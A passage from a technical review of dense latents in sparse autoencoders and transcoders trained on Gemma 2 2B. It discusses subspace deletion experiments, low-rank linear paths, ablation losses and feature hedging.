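More classes may exist. The workshop paper mentions some dense latents active on numbers and others active on topic sentences, but the later survey has no class for either. One of the sentence-position latents in layer 5 responds strongly to topic sentences, so the survey may have classified at least some of the topic-sentence latents as sentence-position latents.

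### Dense features in a transcoder

In April 2025, Brian Chen and Joshua Batson of Anthropic examined the ten densest of the 30 million features in a cross-layer transcoder, a different kind of network from a sparse autoencoder. They found plausible interpretations for six, most of which concern simple properties of the text, such as content words, commas, newlines, and places where a sentence is likely or unlikely to end. The sample is small, and the interpretations are the researchers' best guesses. They were surprised to find interpretable dense features in such a large dictionary, where one might expect them to split into rarer ones.

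An SAE reconstructs the same activations that it reads. A transcoder instead predicts what a feed-forward layer will do with its input. As the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* defines it, a transcoder reads the layer's input $\mathbf{x}$ and minimises

$$\big\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})$ is the layer's true output and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the prediction. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

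Chen and Batson found no opposed pairs among the dense features. The two features closest to opposite in meaning, one for likely sentence ends and one for unlikely ones, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The features for content words, newlines and commas had similarities of about 0.5 with one another, so their effects partly overlapped.

The difference in task can explain this. Suppose the residual stream contains a variable $t$ that can be positive or negative. An SAE has to reproduce $t$ in both directions, which takes two latents. If a feed-forward layer writes something only when $t$ is high, a transcoder needs just one feature, because there is nothing to predict when $t$ is low. If the layer does not respond to $t$ at all, $t$ stays in the residual stream and the transcoder can ignore it. A transcoder would need an opposed pair only if the layer's output rose and fell in proportion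 to $t$. This argument goes a little further than Chen and Batson, who say only that opposed SAE latents need not correspond to opposed transcoder features.

The comparison gives some support to the dense-signal explanation, since frequently active, interpretable features also appear when the task is to predict a computation. But it does not confirm Sun and colleagues' classes, because Chen and Batson saw a clear resemblance only between their densest feature and the workshop paper's latents for phrase-level meaning.

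### Dense latents in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

No comparable survey of BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAEs seems to exist. The closest thing to an interpretation is a single example in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post announcing SAEs that combine the two methods. The first prefix of these SAEs has only 128 latents, to make the most frequent features easier to study. One high-density latent in that prefix, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, "very noisily" tracks prepositions and subordinating conjunctions.

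These words make up roughly a tenth of English text, so a latent that tracked them perfectly would have a density close to the 0.1 threshold. According to the post, Matryoshka SAEs should contain more meaningful dense latents like this one because they are less prone to absorption, but feature hedging, the mixing of correlated features, might spoil them. The noise in the example could be a sign of hedging.

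Deng and colleagues provide indirect evidence from the same layer. The compact component they separate from BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs carries information about the topic of the text, which would fit with context-binding latents. In the results they summarise, they did not interpret the dense latents individually.

Newer Matryoshka SAEs may have few dense latents to study. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a large public collection trained with a form of Matryoshka loss and a frequency penalty that prevented high-frequency features from forming.

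A survey of the existing SAEs could not rely on automatic labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a latent with a label about climate change that is active on more than 96% of tokens. The label may describe some of the latent's strongest activations, but it cannot describe most of its activations. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that automatic methods can even produce plausible explanations for SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

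Some latents in Kenneth and colleagues' chemistry SAEs are active on all tokens except one kind, such as carbon, which almost guarantees a high density. Although this rule accurately describes when they are active, the researchers do not know what these latents are for and suspect that they may result from the SAE's small size.

### Does a function imply a dense feature?

The case for the dense-signal explanation relies on inferring a dense feature from evidence that a latent has a function. This inference is weaker than it may appear, because a direction can affect the output without representing a single dense variable.

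Labels on individual latents can be unreliable because the SAE is free to rotate its latents within a dense subspace. Suppose position in the sentence and position in the paragraph vary independently, by equal amounts, along perpendicular directions. A latent halfway between them would have a correlation of about 0.7 with each, so it would easily pass both tests without representing either one accurately. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility themselves for latents that correlate with both full stops and newlines. The dense signals would still be real in this case.

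Chen and Batson suggest that the same problem might explain some features that nobody can interpret. Each could be part of a subspace that can be interpreted only as a whole.

Feature mixing weakens the inference more. If an SAE merges eight related sparse features into one latent, removing that latent's direction from the residual stream will affect the model whenever any of the eight is present. The ablation would therefore have a real effect on many tokens, even though the model has no separate dense variable. Sun and colleagues say that distinguishing such mixtures from true dense features remains an open problem.

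This objection is stronger for some of the six classes than for others. Every token has a position and every prediction has an entropy, so it is natural to treat those two signals as dense variables. Alphabet and meaningful-word latents are easier to explain as mixtures of sparse features. Each token that begins with R could have its own sparse output direction, and the SAE could assign the part these directions share to one latent. Nouns and verbs could likewise be thousands of sparse features that share a component. The shared part counts as a feature if the model uses it separately from the individual words, but neither the weights nor the part-of-speech test can show whether it does.

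## Taking the dense component away from the autoencoder

If dense latents come from a component of the activations, an SAE trained without that component should have few of them. If they come from the training rule alone, a new set should appear in what remains. Two groups have tested this on Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues removed the dense subspace from the activations before training the SAE. Deng and colleagues left the activations intact but gave the SAE a second, non-sparse way to reconstruct part of them.

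### Deleting the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues worked with TopK SAEs on layer 25, the last layer of the model:

1. They trained an SAE and collected the decoder vectors of its dense latents.
2. They removed the space spanned by these vectors from every activation. If the columns of $\mathbf{Q}$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, each activation $\mathbf{x}$ becomes
$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{x} .$$
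3. They trained a new SAE of the same size on the altered activations.

As a control, they trained a third SAE on activations with the span of an equal number of non-dense latents removed. They ran the whole experiment at widths of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both widths, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original, while the control SAE still had them. The paper plots the densities but does not give a count. Its results section describes "much fewer" dense latents and its introduction "virtually no" dense latents, whereas the earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that none appeared.

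This is strong evidence that the training rule alone is not enough to produce dense latents. The densities in a TopK SAE add up to $k$ whatever its input, so the new SAE had the same total density as the original. With the same loss and selection rule, that total was spread over rarer latents.

The altered activations also still have a direction of greatest variance, as any data do, and most tokens will have a nonzero component along it. The new SAE could have learned dense latents for that direction and others like it, but mostly did not. So the deleted subspace must have differed from the remainder in some way, though it is hard to say how.

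### A control matched by number

Sun and colleagues matched the control by number of latents but do not report matching it by variance, and the two subspaces probably differed greatly in variance. A latent that is active at a fixed strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens contributes variance $p(1-p)a^2$. At a density of 0.2 this is $0.16a^2$, about 90 times as much as at a density of 0.0018, the average for ordinary latents in the earlier worked example. Deleting a direction also removes what other latents contribute along it, so the ratio of variance removed is likely to be smaller, but it would be surprising if the control removed anywhere near as much.

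The density of a latent depends on the size of its variable as well as on how often the variable is present. Take a variable that has a value on every token, is normally distributed around the bias, and is represented by an opposed pair of latents. Suppose a latent is active only when it reduces the squared error by more than $\mu$. Each latent in the pair is then active when the variable is more than $\sqrt{\mu}$ from the centre on its side. If the variable's standard deviation equals $\sqrt{\mu}$, each latent has a density of 0.16 and counts as dense. If the standard deviation is half as large, each has a density of 0.023 and does not count as dense.

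The experiment can therefore be interpreted in two ways. The deleted subspace may have contained nearly all of the signals that are present on most tokens. Or it may have contained nearly all of those large enough for the autoencoder to represent often, leaving behind smaller ones represented by latents that fire too rarely to count as dense. The second interpretation is weaker, but it still attributes dense latents to the activations.

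A control could separate the two explanations by deleting principal components, or the highest-variance non-dense directions, until as much variance had been removed as in the main experiment. If dense latents still appeared, something besides its variance would set the dense subspace apart. There is some indirect evidence for this in the JumpReLU survey, where all but one pair of the dense latents have little of their length in the top five principal components. The dense subspace is therefore not just the few highest-variance directions, though it could still overlap heavily with the next fifty.

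Opposed pairs complicate the matching in the other direction. Two nearly opposite decoder vectors span a plane, with a lot of variance along one axis and perhaps very little along the other, which reflects only their slight mismatch. Deleting a hundred paired dense latents therefore removes a hundred dimensions, of which about half may matter. The control removed just as many dimensions without this duplication and had no comparable effect, which makes the result a little more impressive.

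Sun and colleagues conclude that the presence of this subspace drives the emergence of dense latents, and they read the experiment as support for the dense-signal explanation. But the low-rank explanation predicts the same outcome, since deleting a compact component leaves nothing for dense latents to reconstruct. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the subspace, because Sun and colleagues altered only the SAE's training data and never ran the model on the altered activations. For the same reason, damage to the model can't account for the result.

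### A linear path beside the sparse one

Sun and colleagues suggest that future SAEs might set aside some capacity for dense subspaces. Deng and colleagues built such SAEs by adding a small linear bottleneck of rank $r$ in parallel with a BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAE.

| | Sun and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | 25 | 12 |
| SAE designs | TopK | BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
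| What selects the component | Dense latents of an earlier SAE | Training of the linear path |
| Size of the component | As many dimensions as there were dense latents | 24 dimensions |
| What happens to it | Deleted from the training data | Reconstructed by the linear path |
| Comparison | Deleting as many non-dense directions | The same design without the path, at matched L0 |

The abstract describes the design in words. A standard way to write such a model is

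$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ each have $n$ rows and $r$ columns. The path first computes $r$ numbers, $\mathbf{V}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, and then multiplies each by a column of $\mathbf{U}$ and adds up the results. These numbers can be positive or negative, no selection step sets any of them to zero, and they do not count towards L0. With $r = 24$ and $n = 2{,}304$, the path has about 110,000 weights. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75 million.

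Deng and colleagues describe the path as absorbing dense structure before the sparse reconstruction. This suggests that the sparse encoder reads $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ instead of $\mathbf{x}$, although the abstract does not settle this. The difference matters because if the path is an exact projection and the encoder reads only the remainder, the sparse latents cannot respond to the absorbed component.

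For BatchTopK, the natural loss is the usual one with the new reconstruction in it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

For a Matryoshka SAE, the path would most simply join every nested reconstruction, just as the bias does:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n_p}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\Big(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+\sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big)\Big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} ,$$

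where $n_p$ is the number of prefixes. In this form the path would relieve the first prefix in particular. On a token with no active early latent, the first reconstruction would be the bias plus the linear part, which is much closer to the token than the bias alone. The nested loss would then have less reason to favour very frequent latents at the start of the dictionary.

### Why a linear path finds principal components

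Suppose first that the path is trained alone, on activations whose average has been subtracted, and let $\mathbf{C}$ be their covariance matrix. Whatever $r$-dimensional space the path writes to, its best reconstruction is the perpendicular projection onto that space. If the unit vectors $\mathbf{u}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{u}_r$ span the space and are perpendicular to one another, the average squared error is

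$$\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{r} \mathbf{u}_j^{\top}\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{u}_j .$$

The sum is the total variance along the chosen directions, so the path has to make it as large as possible. Write $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \cdots$ for the variances along the principal components $\mathbf{v}_1, \mathbf{v}_2, \ldots$ of the activations. The sum then equals

$$\sum_i \lambda_i w_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_{j=1}^{r} (\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)^2 .$$

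Each weight $w_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to $r$. The best choice therefore gives weight 1 to each of the $r$ largest variances, which means spanning the top $r$ principal components. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are useful for, credits this result to Baldi and Hornik (1989).

The result determines only the space, because replacing $\mathbf{U}$ by $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{R}$ and $\mathbf{V}^{\top}$ by $\mathbf{R}^{-1}\mathbf{V}^{\top}$, for any invertible $\mathbf{R}$, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The 24 numbers that the path computes therefore have no individual meaning. This freedom is broader than the freedom to rotate that makes individual dense latents hard to interpret.

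In joint training, with the sparse part held fixed, the linear path is fitted to what the sparse latents leave over, $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\mathbf{d}_i$. It should therefore favour directions in which this remainder is large and linearly predictable from the input, which are not necessarily the directions of highest variance. For example, suppose one feature has strength 12 on 1% of tokens and is absent otherwise, and a second variable is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Their variances are 1.43 and 1, so a linear path trained alone with $r = 1$ would take the first. But a sparse latent can represent the first feature by being active on only 1% of tokens, whereas the second variable needs a latent that is active on half of them. In joint training, the path therefore reduces the reconstruction error more by taking the second.

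On layer 12, the jointly trained path apparently learned something close to principal component analysis (PCA), though in principle it could have learned the components that are hardest to code sparsely, which may be quite different. Deng and colleagues identify the absorbed component with the top principal components and the outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates of the residual stream with unusually large values, where massive activations occur. They call the top 24 PCA directions "geometrically near-identical" to the absorbed component.

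The two criteria may agree here, because the variables with the largest variance are also the ones that vary on most tokens. Another possibility is that training corrects for large components first, and the path, being linear, can fit them before the sparse latents have learned anything specific. I don't know of a result that distinguishes these explanations. If the second is right, what the path absorbs depends more on variance than on suitability for sparse coding.

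Delisle and Tan report that in layer 13 of the same model, the first principal component holds about 78% of the variance, and the next 64 together hold about 48% of what remains. The 23 components after the first therefore hold at most about a tenth of the total. Most of the variance lies in one direction and the rest is spread over a long tail, so these figures give no reason to treat 24 as a natural boundary. The abstract of Deng and colleagues' paper gives results only for rank 24. A count of dense latents that fell steeply up to some rank and then levelled off would be much better evidence for a compact component than a result at a single rank.

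The same measurements also show that most of what the residual stream contains beyond its largest direction suits a sparse dictionary better than a low-rank one. In Gemma 2 2B, 64 fixed PCA directions fail to explain 52% of the variance outside the first principal component, and choosing the best 64 components separately for each token still leaves 43% unexplained. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents leaves 21%.

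### Fewer dense latents at the same L0

Adding the rank-24 path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At matched sparsity, it also improved scores on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. In targeted probe perturbation, researchers train a linear classifier for each of several concepts, then remove the latents most relevant to one concept. An SAE scores well if this lowers the accuracy of that concept's classifier but has little effect on the others.

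The reduction is large, and it is direct evidence about the two designs for which there is the least evidence. It agrees with the result of Sun and colleagues, who used a different layer, different designs and a different way of removing the component. A path with 24 dimensions is also about the right size. Each of its coefficients can be negative, so one coefficient can replace an opposed pair of latents, and 24 could replace up to 48 paired latents.

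The abstract omits the baseline counts, so it is hard to say more about the size of the effect. A fall of 84% could be from 50 dense latents to 8 or from 12 to 2. "Up to" means 84% is the best of several results, and the abstract doesn't say which design achieved it or how much the others achieved. Some latents may have only dropped from just above the density threshold to just below it, for instance from 0.12 to 0.09.

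The improvement in the two benchmark scores is harder to interpret, because matching L0 does not match the number of active coefficients. An SAE with an L0 of 40 and a rank-24 path uses 64 numbers to describe each token, and L0 does not count 24 of them. The dense latents that disappear also make room for other latents. In the earlier example, dense latents took 10 of 40 places, so removing 84% of that load would open about 8 more. A dictionary with more places for specific features should do better at probing, whether or not the absorbed component suited sparse coding.

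Delisle and Tan ran such a check on a simpler design. They subtracted the first principal component from the activations, trained a TopK SAE on the rest, and then added the component back. Since this gives the SAE one extra coefficient, they repeated the training with 63 sparse latents instead of 64. On Gemma 2 2B, about two thirds of the gain in reconstruction remained, so the rest came from the extra coefficient. With 24 extra coefficients, the correction could be much larger. The fair comparison for an SAE with $k = 64$ would be one with $k = 40$ and a rank-24 path.

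In Delisle and Tan's experiment on Gemma 2 2B, removing the first principal component lowered the error outside it by only 1.2%, and the damage from inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model by 4.7%. Average accuracy on their sparse-probing tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model they tested. Deng and colleagues used a different layer and different probing tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, these results suggest that the single largest direction was not what limited Deng and colleagues' SAEs on layer 12, and that most of the improvement must come from the other 23 dimensions, the free coefficients or the joint training.

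In other models, the largest direction does occupy many of the active latents. In the TopK SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents on tokens with massive activations are at least slightly aligned with the first principal component. On ordinary tokens, the figure is about 3 for GPT-2 and 1 for Pythia-1.4B, but 27 for Qwen. This fits Deng and colleagues' claim that sparse dictionaries represent such a component inefficiently, although the degree of inefficiency clearly depends on the model.

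Probing scores can improve without a special path. Delisle and Tan report that Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) found that PCA whitening improves sparse probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, even though it makes reconstruction less faithful. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, but it removes no component, so any dense variable remains. Some of the gain may therefore come just from preventing a few large directions from dominating the squared error.

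Removing dense latents from the dictionary in this way leaves fewer unexplained latents for each token, but the reader still has 24 unexplained numbers to interpret. The dense component is now in a place where nobody expects it to be sparse. That is a more honest way to present it, but it doesn't make the component easier to understand.

### Removing the component from the model

Deng and colleagues then tested whether the model needs the component that the path absorbs. Removing it from the residual stream raised the cross-entropy, the model's average loss when predicting the next token, to 7.5 times its normal value. Removing the top 24 PCA directions multiplied the loss by only 2.8, and ablating the 787 sparse latents most aligned with the component multiplied it by 2.9.

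They take the first figure to show that the component is causally necessary. Converting the multiples into losses suggests some caution. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, an evaluation page for a JumpReLU SAE on the same layer, lists a loss of 2.94 nats per token for the intact model and 12.44 when the whole layer is ablated. Using 2.94 as the baseline gives:

| Condition | Multiple of normal loss | Loss in nats |
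|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 2.9 |
| Top 24 PCA directions removed | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| 787 aligned latents ablated | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Equal probability for every token | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Absorbed component removed | 7.5 | 22.1 |

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.5$. Ablating the layer produces almost exactly this loss. A loss of 22 is far worse than uniform guessing. It means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of one in four billion, and so is confidently predicting something else.

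The baseline loss of Deng and colleagues may differ, since it depends on the text. But the damaged model would do better than uniform guessing only if that baseline were below 1.7 nats, and Delisle and Tan measured 3.11 on encyclopedia articles. So the intervention almost certainly did more than withhold information. It gave the later layers an input unlike any in training, and their output was nonsense. Removing the component is very harmful, so the model plainly depends on it in some sense, but the size of the harm is a poor measure of how much useful information the component carries.

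One reason to expect this is that the component includes outlier dimensions. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which removing the weights that generate massive activations severely damaged language models. Such damage is little evidence of what the removed part encodes.

The gap between 7.5 and 2.8 is the most puzzling result in the abstract. If the two spaces are nearly identical, removing either should do about the same damage. Deng and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that the learned component matters more than its variance suggests. More ordinary explanations are possible, and the abstract does not describe the ablation in enough detail to rule them out.

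An experimenter can remove the component by setting it to zero or to its average. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be the mean activation and $\mathbf{P}$ the projection onto the component. Setting the component to zero gives $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{x}$, while setting it to its average gives $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{P}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m})$. The results differ by $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{m}$ on every token, and this constant can be very large in outlier dimensions. PCA normally works on centred data, so an experimenter could easily set the PCA directions to their average and the learned component to zero without intending to treat them differently.

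The learned path also might not be a projection. A linear path trained alone converges to one, but nothing forces a jointly trained path to do so. Suppose the path writes along the first coordinate but reads a mixture of two, so that its output is $x_1 + 5x_2$ in the first coordinate. Subtracting this output from the activation replaces $x_1$ with $-5x_2$, which could well do more damage than deleting $x_1$.

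If neither of these applies, then the small geometric difference between the two spaces must matter a great deal. This is possible because two 24-dimensional spaces can agree closely in 22 dimensions and disagree in two, and a direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the model. It would mean that joint training captures something that PCA misses.

### What the sparse latents still carry

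Ablating the 787 aligned latents did much less harm than removing the component itself. From this, Deng and colleagues conclude that the sparse dictionary encodes the component redundantly, with copies spread over many other latents.

Delisle and Tan prove a result that makes this plausible. Even a signal along a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ has infinitely many exact TopK codes, as long as two or more latents may be active. For a positive signal of size $a$, take a direction $\mathbf{u}$ perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ and two latents with decoder vectors

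$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u} .$$

If both latents are active with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their contributions along $\mathbf{u}$ cancel, and the sum is exactly $a\mathbf{v}$. This works for any $\mathbf{u}$ and any angle $\theta$ below 90°. An L1 penalty would favour a single latent along $\mathbf{v}$, because the pair's total activation is $a/\cos\theta$, which is larger than $a$. TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents but don't penalise their total activation, so the pair's only disadvantage is that it uses one more active latent.

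The same construction shows how badly ablating partly aligned latents can mislead. At $\theta = 60°$, removing one of the two latents leaves a squared error of $a^2$, the same as removing both and losing the entire signal. The error from removing both lies entirely along $\mathbf{v}$, but three quarters of the error from removing one is orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}$, where the two latents no longer cancel.

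This happens in Gemma 2 2B, the model that Deng and colleagues studied. When Delisle and Tan ablated the 585 latents most aligned with the first principal component all at once, the loss rose by 0.98 nats. Removing only those latents' contributions along the component raised it by 0.19, and removing only their contributions outside it raised it by 0.78, so most of the damage came from other things the latents were encoding. Some of the harm from ablating the 787 latents may likewise have nothing to do with the absorbed component. If so, the dictionary encodes the component even more redundantly than it appears to.

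The 0.19-nat loss is tiny next to the losses in the table, even though it comes from a direction that holds most of the variance. Delisle and Tan subtract the average activation before training, so their ablation leaves the average in place. The comparison isn't exact, because latents outside the group of 585 also supply a little of the first component. Still, it suggests that losing the token-to-token variation along the largest direction does not by itself severely damage this model, which makes the treatment of the average a more plausible cause of the larger losses.

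In a second comparison, Deng and colleagues tested topic classification on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The classifier was 98.7% accurate. Its accuracy barely changed when they ablated 2,048 topic-aligned latents, but fell to chance when they removed the absorbed component. On its face, this suggests that a component with 1% of the residual stream's dimensions holds all the topic information the classifier needs.

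The interpretation of this result depends on the classifier. If the classifier uses the model's own output, the result adds nothing, because a model with a loss of 22 nats would fail at any task. If it is a linear probe fitted to intact activations and applied to altered ones, it may fail because its inputs have shifted, even if the information about the topic is still there. Only a probe retrained on the altered activations could show that this information is gone.

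The probing scores give some reason to doubt that the path took all of the topic information away from the sparse latents. Sparse-probing tasks usually include concepts much like topics, such as the category of a news article, so the latents should have become worse at these tasks, but they improved. A good deal of topic information must therefore remain outside the absorbed component, unless the scores somehow include the path's own coefficients or the encoder still picks up the topic while reconstructing something else.

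### What else a linear path can absorb

The two experiments are good evidence for the low-rank explanation's claim that dense latents come from a compact component. They are much weaker evidence for its other claim, that this component is unsuited to sparse coding, because a linear path can also absorb the sum of several correlated features that are each sparse.

In the earlier model of a parent direction with eight children, each child is present on 2% of tokens and has the direction $\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{v} + \alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, with $\alpha^2 = 0.25$. The top principal component of these activations points along the average of the children, $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{v} + \frac{\alpha}{8}\sum_j \mathbf{r}_j$. The variance along it is $8 + \alpha^2 = 8.25$, in units of $p(1-p)$, and along each of the other seven directions it is $\alpha^2 = 0.25$. The top component therefore holds 82.5% of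 the variance. It passes the usual test for a low-rank component even though nothing in the data is dense.

Deleting $\mathbf{w}$, or absorbing it with a path of rank one, leaves each child with

$$\mathbf{u}_i - \mathbf{w} = \alpha\Big(\mathbf{r}_i - \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_j \mathbf{r}_j\Big) .$$

These remainders have no common part, so no single latent can usefully represent all eight. The shared latent, which had a density of 0.15, disappears, and the SAE benefits more from representing the children one by one. Dense latents vanish, the sparse latents become more specific, and probing improves, as Deng and colleagues observed. The deletion experiment of Sun and colleagues would also come out the same way. Neither result therefore shows whether the underlying variable is truly dense or a mixture.

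A linear path can also capture more than the dense component. Researchers have found that much of an SAE's reconstruction error is linearly predictable from the activation being reconstructed, and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) separates this linear part from the rest. A path trained jointly with the SAE would probably absorb as much of that error as its rank allows, whether or not a dense latent had ever represented it. A direct check would be to measure how much of each dense latent's decoder vector, in an SAE without the path, lies in the space that the path later learns.

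Deng and colleagues' results all come from one layer of one model, and there is reason to expect different results elsewhere. The dense subspaces of the middle and last layers differ, so the component deleted at layer 25 is probably not the one absorbed at layer 12. The concentration of variance differs even more between layers. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component holds 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. A path of fixed rank would therefore absorb very different things at those depths, and the number of dense latents it removed at each would be good evidence of whether they depend on variance at all.

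## Tests on artificial data where the true features are known

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so removing a dense component from its activations cannot show whether that component was one dense variable or the shared part of many sparse features. With artificial data, the experimenter chooses each feature's direction and how often and how strongly it is present, then adds the features up to make each activation. After training an SAE on these activations, the experimenter can compare its latents with the true features. If a latent is active more often than every true feature, its density must come from training.

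A latent that responds to several features is active only when at least one of them is present, so its density cannot exceed the sum of their densities. If each feature is present on 0.2% of tokens, feature mixing can explain a dense latent only if the latent mixes at least 50 features, each able to activate it alone.

### Two features and one latent

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* how a latent comes to mix features when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. A latent that perfectly represents one feature contains nothing of the others. If the features are correlated, the SAE can lower its squared error by giving the latent a part of each, which they call feature hedging.

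The simplest case has two features and one latent. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ be perpendicular directions of length one, each with strength 1 when present, and suppose the latent is active with strength 1 exactly when $\mathbf{f}_1$ is present. Let $q_1$ be the probability of $\mathbf{f}_2$ on tokens with $\mathbf{f}_1$, and $q_0$ its probability on tokens without. On tokens without $\mathbf{f}_1$, the reconstruction is just the bias, and the squared error is smallest when the bias equals the average activation, $q_0\mathbf{f}_2$. On tokens with $\mathbf{f}_1$, the bias and the latent together should equal the average there, $\mathbf{f}_1 + q_1\mathbf{f}_2$. The latent therefore has to supply the difference:

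$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{f}_1 + (q_1 - q_0)\,\mathbf{f}_2 .$$

This lowers the average squared error by $p(1-p)(q_1-q_0)^2$ compared with a latent that points along $\mathbf{f}_1$ alone, where $p$ is the density of $\mathbf{f}_1$. For example, suppose 20 out of 100 tokens contain only $\mathbf{f}_1$, 5 contain both features and 75 contain neither. A latent along $\mathbf{f}_1$ alone leaves an average squared error of 0.0475 per token. Adding $0.2\,\mathbf{f}_2$ to its decoder vector reduces the error to 0.04, although the latent no longer represents either feature correctly.

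This derivation simplifies the experiments, but it predicts most of what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained single-latent SAEs with an L1 penalty. In all four of their cases, $\mathbf{f}_1$ was present in 25% of samples.

| Relation between the features | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Predicted share of $\mathbf{f}_2$ | Share the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
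| $\mathbf{f}_2$ occurs only with $\mathbf{f}_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive with a weak penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

In the independent case, the bias learned $\mathbf{f}_2$ with strength 0.2, exactly as predicted. In the second case, the measured share was slightly above 0.2 because the encoder also learned to respond to $\mathbf{f}_2$. If the encoder and decoder vectors are the same and the bias is zero, the best share is 0.24.

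The strong penalty's effect in the third case is harder to explain. Chanin and colleagues point out that an encoder that responds to $\mathbf{f}_2$ activates the latent more often, which the penalty discourages. That would remove $\mathbf{f}_2$ from the encoder vector, but the penalty hardly affects the decoder vector, where the formula still predicts a share of 0.1.

Dorrell reached the same conclusion about the second case from general conditions for an optimal dictionary. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent must include part of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular.

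This mixing can raise the latent's density only in the third case, where $\mathbf{f}_2$ can activate the latent by itself. Density would then rise from 0.25 to at most 0.325, but the latent was already dense because $\mathbf{f}_1$ was. In the second case, $\mathbf{f}_2$ never occurs without $\mathbf{f}_1$, so the latent is still active on 25% of samples. A negative share of $\mathbf{f}_2$ cannot activate the latent where $\mathbf{f}_1$ is absent. In an SAE with one latent, L0 is that latent's density, and Chanin and colleagues likewise note that hedging raises L0 slightly in the third case, but not when $\mathbf{f}_2$ occurs only with $\mathbf{f}_1$ or is negatively correlated with it.

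### Hedging in language models

In a language model, nobody can compare latents with true features, so Chanin and colleagues used an indirect measure. If hedging has put parts of missing features into the existing latents, then adding latents for those features should draw these parts out again. They tested this as follows:

1. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. They made two copies, added 64 new latents to one, and trained both on another 250 million tokens.
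3. They measured how much of the difference between the two copies' original decoder vectors lay in the space spanned by the new latents.
4. They subtracted the same quantity for 64 random directions.

The result, which they call the hedging degree, was above zero in every SAE they tested on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. A very low L0 also increased it in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a narrow dictionary did. BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

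The random directions may be too weak a baseline. New latents learn directions in which the activations vary a lot, and differences between two training runs probably concentrate in those same directions even without hedging. The strong dependence on width is better evidence because the theory predicts it.

In one case study, the researchers added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in HTML code. Among the existing latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. This parent latent had therefore probably contained part of the missing child's direction. Both features are rare in ordinary text, so this hedging did not involve a dense latent.

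### Inner prefixes and a reweighted Matryoshka loss

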